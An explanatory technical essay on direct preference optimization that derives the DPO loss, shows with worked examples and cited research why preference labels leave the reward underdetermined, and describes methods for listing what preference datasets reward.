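# Why the reward in preference tuning is unknown in advance, and why that makes a DPO tune's effects hard to predict

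## What DPO does, and why a known reward would make its effects predictable

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model to favour the kinds of answers that people, or other models acting as judges, have marked as better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique behind ChatGPT's success. Developers adopted it within months. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) lists Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the models trained with DPO or a variant of it. Lambert notes that reinforcement learning did slightly better on quality in several comparisons, but that developers of leading models still use DPO and its relatives heavily because they are simple and allow quick experiments.

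A language model gives a probability to every possible response to a prompt. It works one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Training changes these probabilities, so predicting what DPO will do to a model means predicting which responses will become more or less likely, and by how much. The theory behind DPO contains a formula for this. Its inputs are the starting model, one training setting, and the reward, which is a numerical score for each response. Anyone running DPO has the first two inputs, but nobody has the reward.

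### Preference pairs and the older route

Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example responses until it can follow instructions. They then assemble preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two responses, one labelled better (the chosen response) and one labelled worse (the rejected response). In one dataset that Rafailov and colleagues used, the prompt was a Reddit post, the responses were two summaries of it, and a person had picked the one they preferred.

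Few of the popular datasets now use human labels. According to Lambert, a strong model typically rates the outputs of other models, though some developers skip the rating. For Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, they took the chosen responses from a large model, Qwen 3 32B, and the rejected ones from a smaller one, Qwen 3 0.6B, without writing down what makes a response good.

In RLHF, developers first use the pairs to train a reward model, a separate network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single score. They train it until it tends to score chosen responses above rejected ones. Then they have the language model write responses, score them with the reward model, and use a reinforcement learning algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimization (PPO), to make high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting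 model. Without the penalty, the language model could drift into text that the reward model scores unreliably, or collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers.

The procedure uses a lot of memory because it keeps four models loaded at once, whereas DPO needs two (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*). DPO is meant to achieve the same goal without the reward model or reinforcement learning.

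### Deriving the DPO loss

Write x for a prompt and y for a response. Let π₀(y|x) be the probability that the reference model gives the response, π(y|x) the probability that the model in training gives it, and r(x, y) the reward. RLHF and DPO both look for the model that maximises

average reward − β × (distance from the reference model).

The average is over responses sampled from the model in training. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the same responses, of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)). It is zero when the two models agree exactly. Beta (β) is the training setting mentioned above. The larger it is, the more reward the model must gain to justify moving a given distance from the reference model.

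Both terms are averages over the same responses, so they combine. For one prompt, the quantity to maximise is the average of

r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ).

Divide by β and flip the sign, and the task becomes to minimise the average of

log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) − r(x, y)/β.

Now r/β is the same thing as log exp(r/β), so the reward can move inside the logarithm. That leaves the average of the log of a fraction, with π(y|x) on top and π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) underneath. The bottom of the fraction is nearly a set of probabilities. It is positive wherever the reference model gives a response any chance at all, but it does not add up to 1. Dividing it by its total,

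Z(x) = the sum over all responses y of π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β),

repairs this and leaves behind a term, −log Z(x), that no choice of π can affect. What remains to minimise is the KL divergence between π and the repaired distribution. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when two distributions are identical, so the best possible model is the repaired distribution itself:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

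Each response's new probability is its old probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities of all responses sum to 1. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) calls this an "exponential tilt" of the starting model.

The formula goes from a reward to a model, while the data consist of labels. The link between rewards and labels is the Bradley-Terry rule, which R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952 for the statistics of paired comparisons. It turns a gap between two rewards into the probability that a judge will prefer one response to the other:

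P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred. If their rewards differ by 1, the higher-reward response has about a 73% chance of being preferred, and if they differ by 2, about 88%. RLHF uses this rule to train its reward model, adjusting the scores to make the observed labels as probable as possible.

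Rafailov and colleagues ran the reweighting formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

Z(x) is a sum over every text the model could produce, far too many to add up. But it depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both responses in a pair, and the Bradley-Terry rule uses only the gap between them. It cancels. The probability of a label now depends on nothing except the two models, and training can adjust π directly to make the labels probable. For one preference pair the DPO loss is

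−log σ( β log( π(chosen) / π₀(chosen) ) − β log( π(rejected) / π₀(rejected) ) ),

and training lowers the average of this over the dataset.

In DPO, the quantity β log(π/π₀), usually called the implicit reward, replaces the reward model's score. At the first step of training π equals π₀, so the implicit reward is zero for every response and the loss is log 2, about 0.69, on every pair. Each update then pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down, with more force on pairs that the implicit reward still ranks incorrectly. DPO therefore does learn a reward model, which is the language model itself compared with its starting point. Lambert identifies the belief that DPO trains on preferences without any reward as a common misunderstanding.

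### A forecast with a known reward

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses and somebody has written down the reward for each. The forecast is then arithmetic.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Tuned probability, β = 1 | Tuned probability, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

With β = 1, the multipliers exp(reward/β) are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Multiplying these by the reference probabilities gives 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74, and dividing each result by their total, 2.15, gives the tuned probabilities in the table. Halving β squares the multipliers, to 1, 7.39 and 54.6, and response C then goes from one answer in ten under the reference model to two in three.

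The formula gives the best compromise between reward and penalty. At β = 1, the tuned model has an average reward of 1.06 and a penalty of 0.30, for a net of 0.77. A model that always answered C would have a reward of 2 and a penalty of 2.30, for a net of −0.30. The reference model has an average reward of 0.5 and no penalty, so its net is also 0.5.

Because Z(x) cancels, working backwards from the tuned model in the example recovers the gaps between the rewards but not their level. At β = 1, the implicit rewards are −0.77, 0.23 and 1.23, each 0.77 below the true rewards of 0, 1 and 2. The labels and the tuned probabilities depend only on the gaps.

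The forecast depends as much on the reference model as on the reward. If a fourth response had the same reward as C, 2, but a reference probability of one in a million, tuning at β = 1 would raise that probability only to between three and four in a million, so a user would almost never see the response.

Nobody can list every response a real model could give, but a known reward would still make it possible to predict much of DPO's effect before any training. The new odds between any two responses are the old odds times exp(reward gap/β), so calculating them doesn't require Z(x). To predict how often the tuned model would refuse, for example, a forecaster could sample a few thousand responses from the reference model, weight each by exp(reward/β), and calculate the weighted share of refusals. This works as long as the weight isn't concentrated on a few rare samples.

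Rafailov and colleagues ran one experiment in which the reward was known. The task was to continue the opening words of a film review so that the result was positive, and an existing sentiment classifier served as the true reward. They sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings from a fine-tuned GPT-2 model, used the classifier to label the six possible pairs in each set of four, and trained on those pairs. Because they had the true reward, they could plot reward against distance from the reference model for 22 training runs with various methods and settings. DPO achieved the highest reward at every distance, beating even a version of PPO that trained on the classifier's own scores. No such classifier existed for their other two tasks, summarising posts and answering users' questions, so they asked GPT-4 which of two responses was better and counted wins. This measures a model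 after training but gives no way to calculate the result beforehand.

### What is missing in practice

In RLHF, developers can at least examine the reward model before they train the language model against it. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) examined ten openly available reward models. They asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer, about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens depending on the model family. Reward models with similar training ranked the answers quite differently. Some gave markedly low scores to words for groups such as Black people, Jews and gay people, possibly as a side effect of training for harmlessness. A developer who found this could discard the reward model before using it to train a language model. Christian and colleagues also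 tried the more conventional approach of reading the answer probabilities of fine-tuned language models, but common tokens such as "The" and "A" obscured the interesting ones.

In DPO, the implicit reward is computed from the ratio of the tuned model's probabilities to the reference model's, which removes that sort of background frequency. But before training this ratio is 1 for every response, so the reward can't be read from it until the model has been tuned.

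We distinguish three rewards. The *intended reward* is the scoring rule the developers had in mind when they built the dataset, such as one that favors helpful answers with no false claims. An *encoded reward* is any scoring rule that fits the dataset's labels, and usually many fit equally well. The *implicit reward* is β log(π/π₀), the one the model ends up with. The known-reward forecast relies on all three being the same, but in a real DPO run they can differ.

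Bhalla and colleagues write the encoded reward as a sum of terms, one for each concept that separates chosen from rejected responses, on the simplifying assumption that the concepts are statistically independent. Each term then multiplies the response probabilities by its own factor. The encoded reward differs from the intended one because some of the terms are for properties that merely accompany the good responses. *Predictive Data Debugging*, a plain-language account of the research by Goodfire, the interpretability company behind it, gives longer answers, more emojis and more flattery as typical examples.

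The three-response example shows how much one such term can matter. Suppose response B uses bullet points and judges tended to prefer them, which adds 1 to its reward. The rewards are now 0, 2 and 2, and at β = 1 the tuned probabilities are 0.17, 0.62 and 0.21. A developer forecasting from the intended reward would expect B about 38% of the time but get it 62% of the time. C, the response the developer most wanted, gains far less than planned. Developers usually learn of such errors only by testing the finished model. This happened with Olmo 3, which became less safe during DPO on a curated dataset, according to the 2026 post *Where do LLM values come from*.

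The implicit reward depends on the network and its training as well as on the encoded reward. The reweighting formula assumes that the model can produce any set of probabilities, which real networks cannot do because they have far fewer parameters than there are combinations of prompt and response. An update that makes one response more likely also changes the probabilities of others. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) proves that DPO then settles on the reward that best fits the comparisons, among the rewards the network can represent, and that which reward fits best depends on which pairs are most common in the dataset.

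Their example has three responses with true rewards of 3, 2 and 1, which the starting model gives with equal probability. The model has one adjustable parameter, and increasing it makes the middle response more likely and the best one less likely. Most of the dataset compares the middle response with the worst, so training increases the parameter to fit those comparisons. The tuned model then prefers the middle response to the best, and its average true reward is lower than before training. This happens even though the labels follow the true reward exactly and are unlimited in number, so clean labels are not enough to guarantee an improvement. The example doesn't show how often a full-size model would suffer anything this bad, because a one-parameter model is an extreme case and the analysis holds for large β, where the model stays near its starting point.

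Studying an ordinary reward model trained on the same pairs gives decent evidence about what the labels support, but weaker evidence about what a DPO-tuned model will learn from them. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared explicit reward models, which compute a score from the network's internal summary of the response, with implicit ones of the DPO kind. Both kinds were trained on the same data with the same loss, starting from the same six models of roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters. The implicit models depended more on the particular tokens in a response, so raising the implicit reward of one response could leave the reward of a paraphrase unchanged or even lower it. They also generally ranked paraphrased or translated test responses less accurately than the explicit models did, though they did as well or better on mathematics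 and code.

A finished model's implicit reward measures how much tuning changed a response's probability relative to the reference model, not how often the model produces that response. A response can therefore have a high implicit reward and still be extremely rare, like the one-in-a-million response above. Razin and colleagues trained a small model on pairs in which the chosen response was a Hamiltonian cycle, a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to its start, and the rejected response was not. On new networks, the implicit reward was higher for the correct route 99.3% of the time, but the model generated no correct routes when asked to produce one.

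The answers users get also depend on how they sample from the model. Most systems apply a temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities during sampling; at temperature 0 the model always outputs its most probable next token. Rafailov and colleagues found that GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones about 61% of the time at temperature 0. When they gave the same model news articles to summarise, it won 36% of comparisons at temperature 0 and 31% at 0.25. The PPO model was more sensitive to temperature, and at high temperatures its performance on the Reddit posts could fall to that of the base model it came from. Temperature can also change the answer in the worked example. At β = 1 the tuned model gives B a probability of 0.38 and C 0.34. If each response were a single token, a user sampling at temperature 0 would always get B and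 never the response with the highest reward.

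## Why preference labels do not settle the reward

A preference label is evidence only about the gap between the rewards of two responses. Even when a model fits millions of labels as well as the Bradley-Terry rule allows, many different rewards are still consistent with all of them. Some of these rewards lead to the same tuned model, but others lead to models that behave quite differently.

### Responses that nobody compared

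Adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves the gaps between them unchanged, so we can't detect the shift from the labels. This particular ambiguity is harmless because, as Rafailov and colleagues prove, two rewards that differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt lead to the same best model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, describes rewards as identifiable "only up to prompt-dependent shifts". The only loss is that we can't compare rewards across prompts, so a poem with a reward of 3 isn't necessarily a better answer than tax advice with a reward of 1.

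The constant matters when it is added only to the rewards of responses that appear in pairs. We can't detect it from the labels in this case either, but it changes the total probability of the rated responses. Any probability they lose goes to responses that nobody rated.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with reference probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and β is 1. Judges compare A with B many times and prefer A in 75% of cases. Nobody compares C with anything. The DPO loss is lowest when A's implicit reward exceeds B's by ln 3, about 1.10, because σ(ln 3) = 0.75. A and B started out equally likely, so a model that reaches this minimum makes A three times as likely as B. C doesn't appear in the loss, so every model with that three-to-one ratio has the same average loss, 0.562, down from 0.693 before training, whatever probability it gives C.

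One such model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Another gives them 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6. In the second model, A is less likely than before training, although judges preferred it, and C has the highest implicit reward (1.10, against −0.29 for A and −1.39 for B).

Each of these models is the right answer for some true reward. With B's reward set at 0 and A's at 1.10, the result depends entirely on what C is worth:

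| True reward of C | Tuned probability of A | Tuned probability of B | Tuned probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (as good as B) | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1.10 (as good as A) | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| 2.48 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

C could be an excellent answer that isn't in the dataset, or it could be gibberish, and the labels are equally consistent with both.

Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) prove the general version in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. If a model minimises the DPO loss, so does any model that multiplies its probabilities for all the rated responses to a prompt by a common factor and spreads the remaining probability over the unrated responses in any way. A typical dataset has two responses per prompt, but a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 different responses of 100 tokens. Nearly every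 response to a training prompt is therefore in C's position, and so is every response to a prompt outside the dataset.

### Features that always appear together

What a real network learns about A will also affect C if the two responses share properties. But the labels may not determine how much each property is worth, so knowing C's properties may not be enough to work out its reward.

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of accuracy and length, and that in every pair one response is one unit more accurate and one unit longer than the other. If judges prefer that response 75% of the time, the labels fix the sum of the two weights at ln 3 but not how it is divided between them. On a new prompt where one answer is one unit more accurate but one unit shorter, its reward advantage is the accuracy weight minus the length weight, which the labels don't determine.

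| Weight for accuracy | Weight for length | Win rate in the dataset | Predicted win rate for the short, accurate answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 75% | 50% |
| 0 | 1.10 | 75% | 25% |

If neither weight is negative, the accurate answer's predicted win rate can be anywhere from 25% to 75%. If judges dislike length, it can be even higher. Weights of 2.20 on accuracy and −1.10 on length also add up to ln 3, and they imply that the accurate, shorter answer wins 96% of the time.

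A small β makes this worse, because tuning multiplies the odds of one answer over the other by exp(reward gap/β). If the reference model was equally likely to write either answer to the new prompt, then at β = 1 the tuned model writes the accurate one between 25% and 75% of the time. At β = 0.1, the odds could be as high as about 59,000 to 1 in favor of either answer, and the labels don't determine which.

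Properties rarely coincide this perfectly in real datasets, but some ways of building a dataset come close. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) derive what DPO learns without assuming that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry rule. If the chosen and rejected responses are independent draws from two sources, the encoded reward of a response is the log of the ratio of its probability under the chosen source to its probability under the rejected source. In the Olmo 3 recipe that Lambert describes, the two sources are a large Qwen model and a small one. The encoded reward is therefore higher for text that is more typical of the large model, whether because of better reasoning or because of a habit of phrasing or layout that the small model lacks. If a response never appears in the data from either source, the observed ratio is zero over zero, which is undefined.

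### Which responses the data must include

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, asked how much of the space of responses a dataset must cover for DPO to be reliable. They assume that the response pairs are sampled from the reference model, and they use the ratio π(y|x)/π₀(y|x), which is how much likelier a tuned model is to give a response than the reference model was. Global coverage means that this ratio is at most some constant K for every response and every model that training could produce. Local coverage requires such a limit only for models within a given KL distance of the reference model. They prove that DPO needs global coverage, while local coverage is enough for online RLHF, which scores fresh samples from the model during training.

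Their argument that DPO needs global coverage uses three responses, one of which the reference model never gives. If the other two each start with probability 0.5 and have a true reward of 0, the best possible model is the reference model itself. If their implicit rewards come out at −0.1 instead, each one's probability falls to about 0.452, and the third response gets the remaining 0.095. The tuned model then sometimes gives a response that the reference model never would, so its KL penalty is infinite, even though its implicit reward is almost right on all the data.

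*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives a more drastic example with the same reference probabilities and a single comparison, in which the first response is preferred to the second. A model that gives the first response 10% of the time, the second never and the third 90% of the time minimises the DPO loss. PPO could not arrive at that model, because the best model for any reward multiplies each reference probability by some factor, and the third response's reference probability is zero. The paper also proves that every solution PPO can reach minimises the DPO loss, but PPO cannot reach every model that does so.

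Real language models give every response at least a tiny probability, so neither example applies literally. If C starts with a probability of 0.2, as in the earlier example, a reward model could overrate it, and PPO would then raise its probability to 0.6, just as DPO might. RLHF still has two practical advantages. Developers commonly clip or normalise a reward model's scores, which limits how far any response's probability can rise, and Song and colleagues' proof for RLHF relies on such a limit. PPO also applies its KL penalty to whatever the model currently writes, including responses that nobody rated, while DPO's penalty acts only through the responses in the pairs.

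Gopalan and colleagues dispute how much coverage explains. They point out that Song and colleagues show a bad model can fit the data accurately, but don't show that DPO would ever settle on one. They also show that good coverage isn't enough. In their one-parameter example, the three responses start out equally likely, so K is only 3, yet DPO ends up favouring the middle response over the best one. DPO would have learned the right order if most pairs had compared those two responses. The results are compatible, because Song and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the implicit reward closely fits the true reward on the data, which a one-parameter model can't achieve.

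For a full-size model, the guarantee is too weak to use as it stands. Among 10^500 possible responses, the least likely has a reference probability of at most 10^−500, so if training could produce any model, K would have to be at least 10^500. A developer can instead hope for coverage of the properties that matter, which depends on how the network generalises.

The experiments suggest that DPO does worse than PPO when the preference pairs come from a source other than the model being tuned. Xu and colleagues trained small networks on a toy problem with eight prompts and eight responses. DPO raised the probability of one unrated response from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO kept such responses rare. They then trained Llama 2 7B on SafeRLHF, a dataset of answers with safety labels. Starting from a model that had learned to follow instructions on a different dataset, DPO produced safe answers 55% of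 the time and PPO 99.5%. DPO reached 72% when they first fine-tuned the starting model on SafeRLHF's safe answers, though some of that gain may come from imitating those answers. Stronger evidence came when they had the model write new responses, labelled these with a reward model and repeated the process. By the third round, DPO gave safe answers 99.9% of the time, although they were less helpful than PPO's.

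### When the ambiguity matters

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) provides a general way to tell harmful ambiguity about the reward from harmless ambiguity. The ambiguity is harmless for a given purpose if all the rewards that would have produced the same data lead to the same result for that purpose. For predicting a DPO tune, it is harmless not to know whether a constant has been added to the reward of every response to a prompt. But the reward of C and the division of weight between accuracy and length are also unknown, and these can change the tune's effects.

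Their results are for simplified decision problems with unlimited data. One surprising result is that judges who make mistakes can reveal more about the reward than judges who don't. If judges err as the Bradley-Terry rule describes, more often on close calls than on obvious ones, the error rate for each pair of responses shows how far apart their rewards are. Comparisons without errors reveal only the order of the responses, so multiplying every reward by ten would not change any label.

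The scale of the rewards doesn't affect which response is best, but it matters for forecasting a DPO tune because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. If A had beaten B in every comparison, the DPO loss would keep falling as the gap between them grew, so no finite gap would fit best and the final gap would depend on when training stopped. Most preference datasets have one label per pair, so they don't directly record how often judges would disagree. A network can only learn this by generalising across similar pairs.

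Skalse and colleagues also prove that when a reward learned in one environment is used in another, it can be almost arbitrary wherever the same action has different consequences in the new environment. This theorem doesn't apply directly to language models, because adding a given token to a text always produces the same longer text. But Skalse and colleagues also note that if the two environments have few situations in common, the learned reward depends mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit equally well. Much the same applies when a DPO-tuned model answers an unfamiliar prompt.

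### What narrows the choice

An optimist can object that training doesn't pick at random among the models with the lowest loss. The starting model, dataset and training settings determine the result, and there are reasons to expect a sensible one.

One reason is the penalty for moving away from the reference model. In the A, B and C example, the model with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 has a KL distance of 0.10 from the reference model, and the one with 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6 has a distance of 0.43. Of all the models with the lowest loss, the closest to the reference has probabilities of about 0.58, 0.19 and 0.22. A preference for staying close would therefore rule out the strange result. However, the KL distance depends on C's probability, and the finished DPO loss doesn't.

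Song and colleagues restore the missing term with hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), which adds to the DPO loss a KL penalty on responses sampled from the model during training. This requires no new labels. When a 2.8-billion-parameter model was trained to summarise Reddit posts, HyPO reduced the KL distance from the reference model from 69 to 49 and raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 44% to 50.5%. Ordinary DPO had therefore moved the model further from the reference than it needed to. The penalty keeps the model closer to the reference but adds no information about C. If C is the best response, a model that stays close to the reference will use it too seldom.

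The way networks learn also narrows the choice. Suppose each response has its own adjustable score, and we get the probabilities by exponentiating the scores and rescaling. Gradient descent, the standard training method, would then raise A's score and lower B's by the same amount while leaving C's alone. This gives a single result, with probabilities of about 0.62 for A, 0.21 for B and 0.18 for C. Language models come close to this in simple cases. When Kim and colleagues took one training step on a single pair, most other responses barely changed, but one similar in meaning to the chosen response became noticeably more likely.

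This spillover is useful when similar responses deserve similar rewards. Song and colleagues built an artificial problem with 100 responses, each described by 16 numbers, and a reward that was a weighted sum of those numbers. They labelled 10,000 pairs drawn from 50 of the responses, which did not include the best one. DPO still raised the probability of the best response, while the chosen responses in the data became less likely on average. In a second problem, the responses had no features in common, and half of them never appeared in a pair. DPO made that half more likely on average, although the data contained no information about their quality.

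In the first problem, the 50 rated responses varied in all 16 directions, so the labels contained enough information to work out every weight. When accuracy and length always increase together, the pairs vary in only one of two directions. Even a better network can't work out the two weights separately, because the labels don't contain that information.

In such cases the reward depends on the network's inductive bias, which differs between starting models. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B on the same pairs with the same settings. They then scored one-word answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. The Llama-based model ranked words for individual achievement, such as "success", higher than the Gemma-based one did, while the Gemma-based one favoured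 words for relationships, such as "love". The difference was largest early in training and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, reports that reward models slightly favour text written by the language model they were built from, even when the reward models are separated by training data.

These experiments used separate reward models, so they are indirect evidence about DPO. But Christian and colleagues found the same leanings in the probabilities that Llama and Gemma assigned to the words before any reward training, so a developer could measure this part of the bias in advance.

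*Differential Information* (Won, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves that DPO's log-ratio reward is the only form of reward that recovers the desired model, provided that the pairs contain the information needed to reach that model from the reference model. The proof assumes that the dataset is large enough to cover all possible responses, so the theorem is a good argument for DPO's formula but doesn't help with responses that are missing from the data.

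### What more labels can settle

Under Song and colleagues' guarantee for DPO, the tuned model falls short of the best one by at most a multiple of K√ε. Here ε is the average squared error of the implicit reward on responses like those in the data, and K depends on which responses the data include. More labels of the same kind reduce ε, as long as the network can represent the true reward, but they don't change K.

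In the A, B and C example, suppose A wins 75 of 100 comparisons with B. A's true win rate is then probably between 67% and 83%, so the reward gap is probably between about 0.7 and 1.6. With 10,000 comparisons and the same win rate, the range for the gap narrows to 1.05 to 1.14. In both cases the probability of C could be almost anything from 0 to 1. Comparing C with A 100 times would narrow the range for C more than another million comparisons of A with B.

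The same goes for accuracy and length. If a dataset has 10,000 pairs, and the more accurate response is the shorter one in 200 of them, those 200 pairs are the only evidence about how to divide the weight between the two. Adding more pairs like the other 9,800 would make the estimate of the weights' sum more precise but leave the division as uncertain as before. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that when each of two data sources resolves some ambiguity that the other leaves open, combining them leaves less ambiguity than either alone.

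Large datasets usually contain a mixture, so adding pairs often helps with both kinds of uncertainty. Christian and colleagues repeated their experiment with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs and found that the difference between Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models shrank as the data grew, though it took roughly 100,000 pairs to overcome most of it. Reward models built from Qwen, a third family, still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. In another team's reward models, a striking difference between Llama and Gemma remained after more than 630,000 pairs, although that team also used a training method designed to preserve more of the original model.

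Some uncertainty about the reward would disappear with unlimited data but remains in practice. When one model writes the chosen responses and another writes the rejected ones, both give every possible text some probability, so an infinite sample would determine the encoded reward of every response. Real datasets are far too small for that. Unified Feedback, which Christian and colleagues used to compare dataset sizes, has about 850,000 pairs, and the reward of any response outside those pairs still depends on how the network generalises.

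## Reading the dataset to list what it rewards

Before training, the labels are the best evidence about the reward, though they can't fully determine it. Nobody can find the overall pattern by reading tens of thousands of pairs, so the practical approach is to list properties of the responses, such as bullet points or refusals, and estimate how strongly the labels favour or penalise each one. This list is an estimate of the reward encoded in the dataset, and since 2024 several groups have automated most of the work of making it.

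### Prompts, response pairs and labels

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, write the probability of an example in a preference dataset as a product, with one factor for each part of the example:

P(prompt) × P(response pair, given the prompt) × P(label, given the prompt and the pair).

The prompts determine which situations the dataset covers. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) used a Llama model to sort the prompts of four general-purpose DPO datasets by task. Requests for information made up between 37% and 51% of each dataset. Mathematics made up 29% of the ORPO dataset but 17% of TuluDPO.

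Labels can show what judges prefer only for properties that differ between the two responses in a pair. Movva and colleagues call such a property a *measurable preference*. If both responses in every pair reflect secular values, or both reflect traditional ones, the labels can't show which values the judges prefer. An *expressed preference* is a measurable preference that also predicts the label. Emoji use is measurable in any dataset where one response often has more emojis than the other, but it is expressed only if the judges tend to pick, or avoid, the response with more.

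The responses that annotators compare strongly affect what can be learned from their labels. PRISM and Community Alignment gave annotators the same instructions for holding conversations about values with a language model. PRISM's responses came from 21 models sampled at high temperature, and they differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question. For Community Alignment, a single model wrote four responses with deliberately diverse values, and these differ more in content, such as whether they bring up social justice or the environment. PRISM's labels therefore contain a lot of information about refusals and rather little about which content people like.

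Before paying for labels, a developer can list which preferences the dataset can measure. If the responses don't vary in the property of interest, sampling new ones at that stage is cheaper than finding this out after training.

The labels also need checking. Djuhera and colleagues scored the pairs with an independent reward model, which gave the chosen response the higher score in only 70–80% of pairs in each of the four datasets. Some of the remaining pairs are probably close calls or mistakes by the reward model, but a developer who assumes that the chosen response is better in nearly every pair is likely to be wrong.

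### Making the list

Movva and colleagues released their method as a preprint in October 2025. It starts with an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. They embed both responses in a pair and subtract one list from the other. The result represents how the responses differ, but people can't interpret any single number in it.

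They then train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on these differences. An SAE is a small network that reconstructs its input from a few active features, so each feature tends to capture a recurring pattern. Theirs has 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair. A feature's value is positive if the first response has more of the property and negative if the second does. SAEs used to interpret a language model's internals often have tens of thousands of features, but Movva and colleagues found that adding more here mostly produced near-duplicates and hardly improved label prediction.

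GPT-5 then describes each feature by reading five pairs in which it is strongly active and stating what separates the responses. A smaller model judges which response in each of 300 other pairs better fits the description. Movva and colleagues keep the feature only if these judgments correlate significantly with the feature's values. Across seven datasets, an average of about 20 of the 32 features passed. The average correlation for all features was only 0.33, so a description is a rough guide to what activates a feature, and Movva and colleagues advise reading some of the pairs behind it.

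Finally, they estimate how each feature relates to the labels with a logistic regression:

P(first response preferred) = σ( a + w × feature value + g × difference in word count ).

This is the Bradley-Terry rule with the reward gap written as a sum. The weight w is the reward per unit of the feature, g is the reward per extra word, and a accounts for any tendency to pick the first response. Including the word count keeps a feature from getting credit just for making responses longer. Length is still part of the encoded reward, so a forecaster has to include g in the list of what the dataset rewards.

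Movva and colleagues run this regression separately for each feature and report the result as a change in win rate. These changes can't be added together. If headings and bold text usually occur in the same responses, the figure for each includes some of the other's effect.

To see how much of the labels the whole list explains, they also predicted each label from all the features at once. They scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that a predictor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; guessing gives 0.5. The features averaged 0.672 over five datasets. A reward model trained on the same data, which served as an estimate of the best achievable score, averaged 0.766. The averages conceal large differences:

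| Dataset | AUC of the feature list | AUC of the reward model | Share of the reward model's gain over chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.789 | 30% |

Some Community Alignment annotators wrote down why they chose a response, and the method never used these explanations. An AI judge matched 60% of them to at least one of the four features active for the pair of responses, compared with 33% for four inactive features picked at random. This is decent evidence that the features often reflect reasons people would recognise.

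AI judges now label many preference datasets, and the method also works on their choices. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, applied it to about 27,700 pairs labelled by GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The features predicted the three models' choices with AUCs of 0.61 to 0.66, and 18 of the 32 had names that passed a similar test. Features taken from a network trained to predict the choices reached 0.81 to 0.84, but at most six of those 32 could be named. Part of the network's advantage may come from the prompts, which it used and the readable features did not.

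### What real datasets reward

LMArena is a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. Markdown formatting, such as headings and bold text, raises a response's win rate there by 19 percentage points. Refusing the request lowers it by 31 points, the largest effect Movva and colleagues found in that dataset. They read the pairs in which this feature was strongest and found that the refusals were mostly appropriate responses to toxic requests, but voters had overwhelmingly picked the unsafe alternative.

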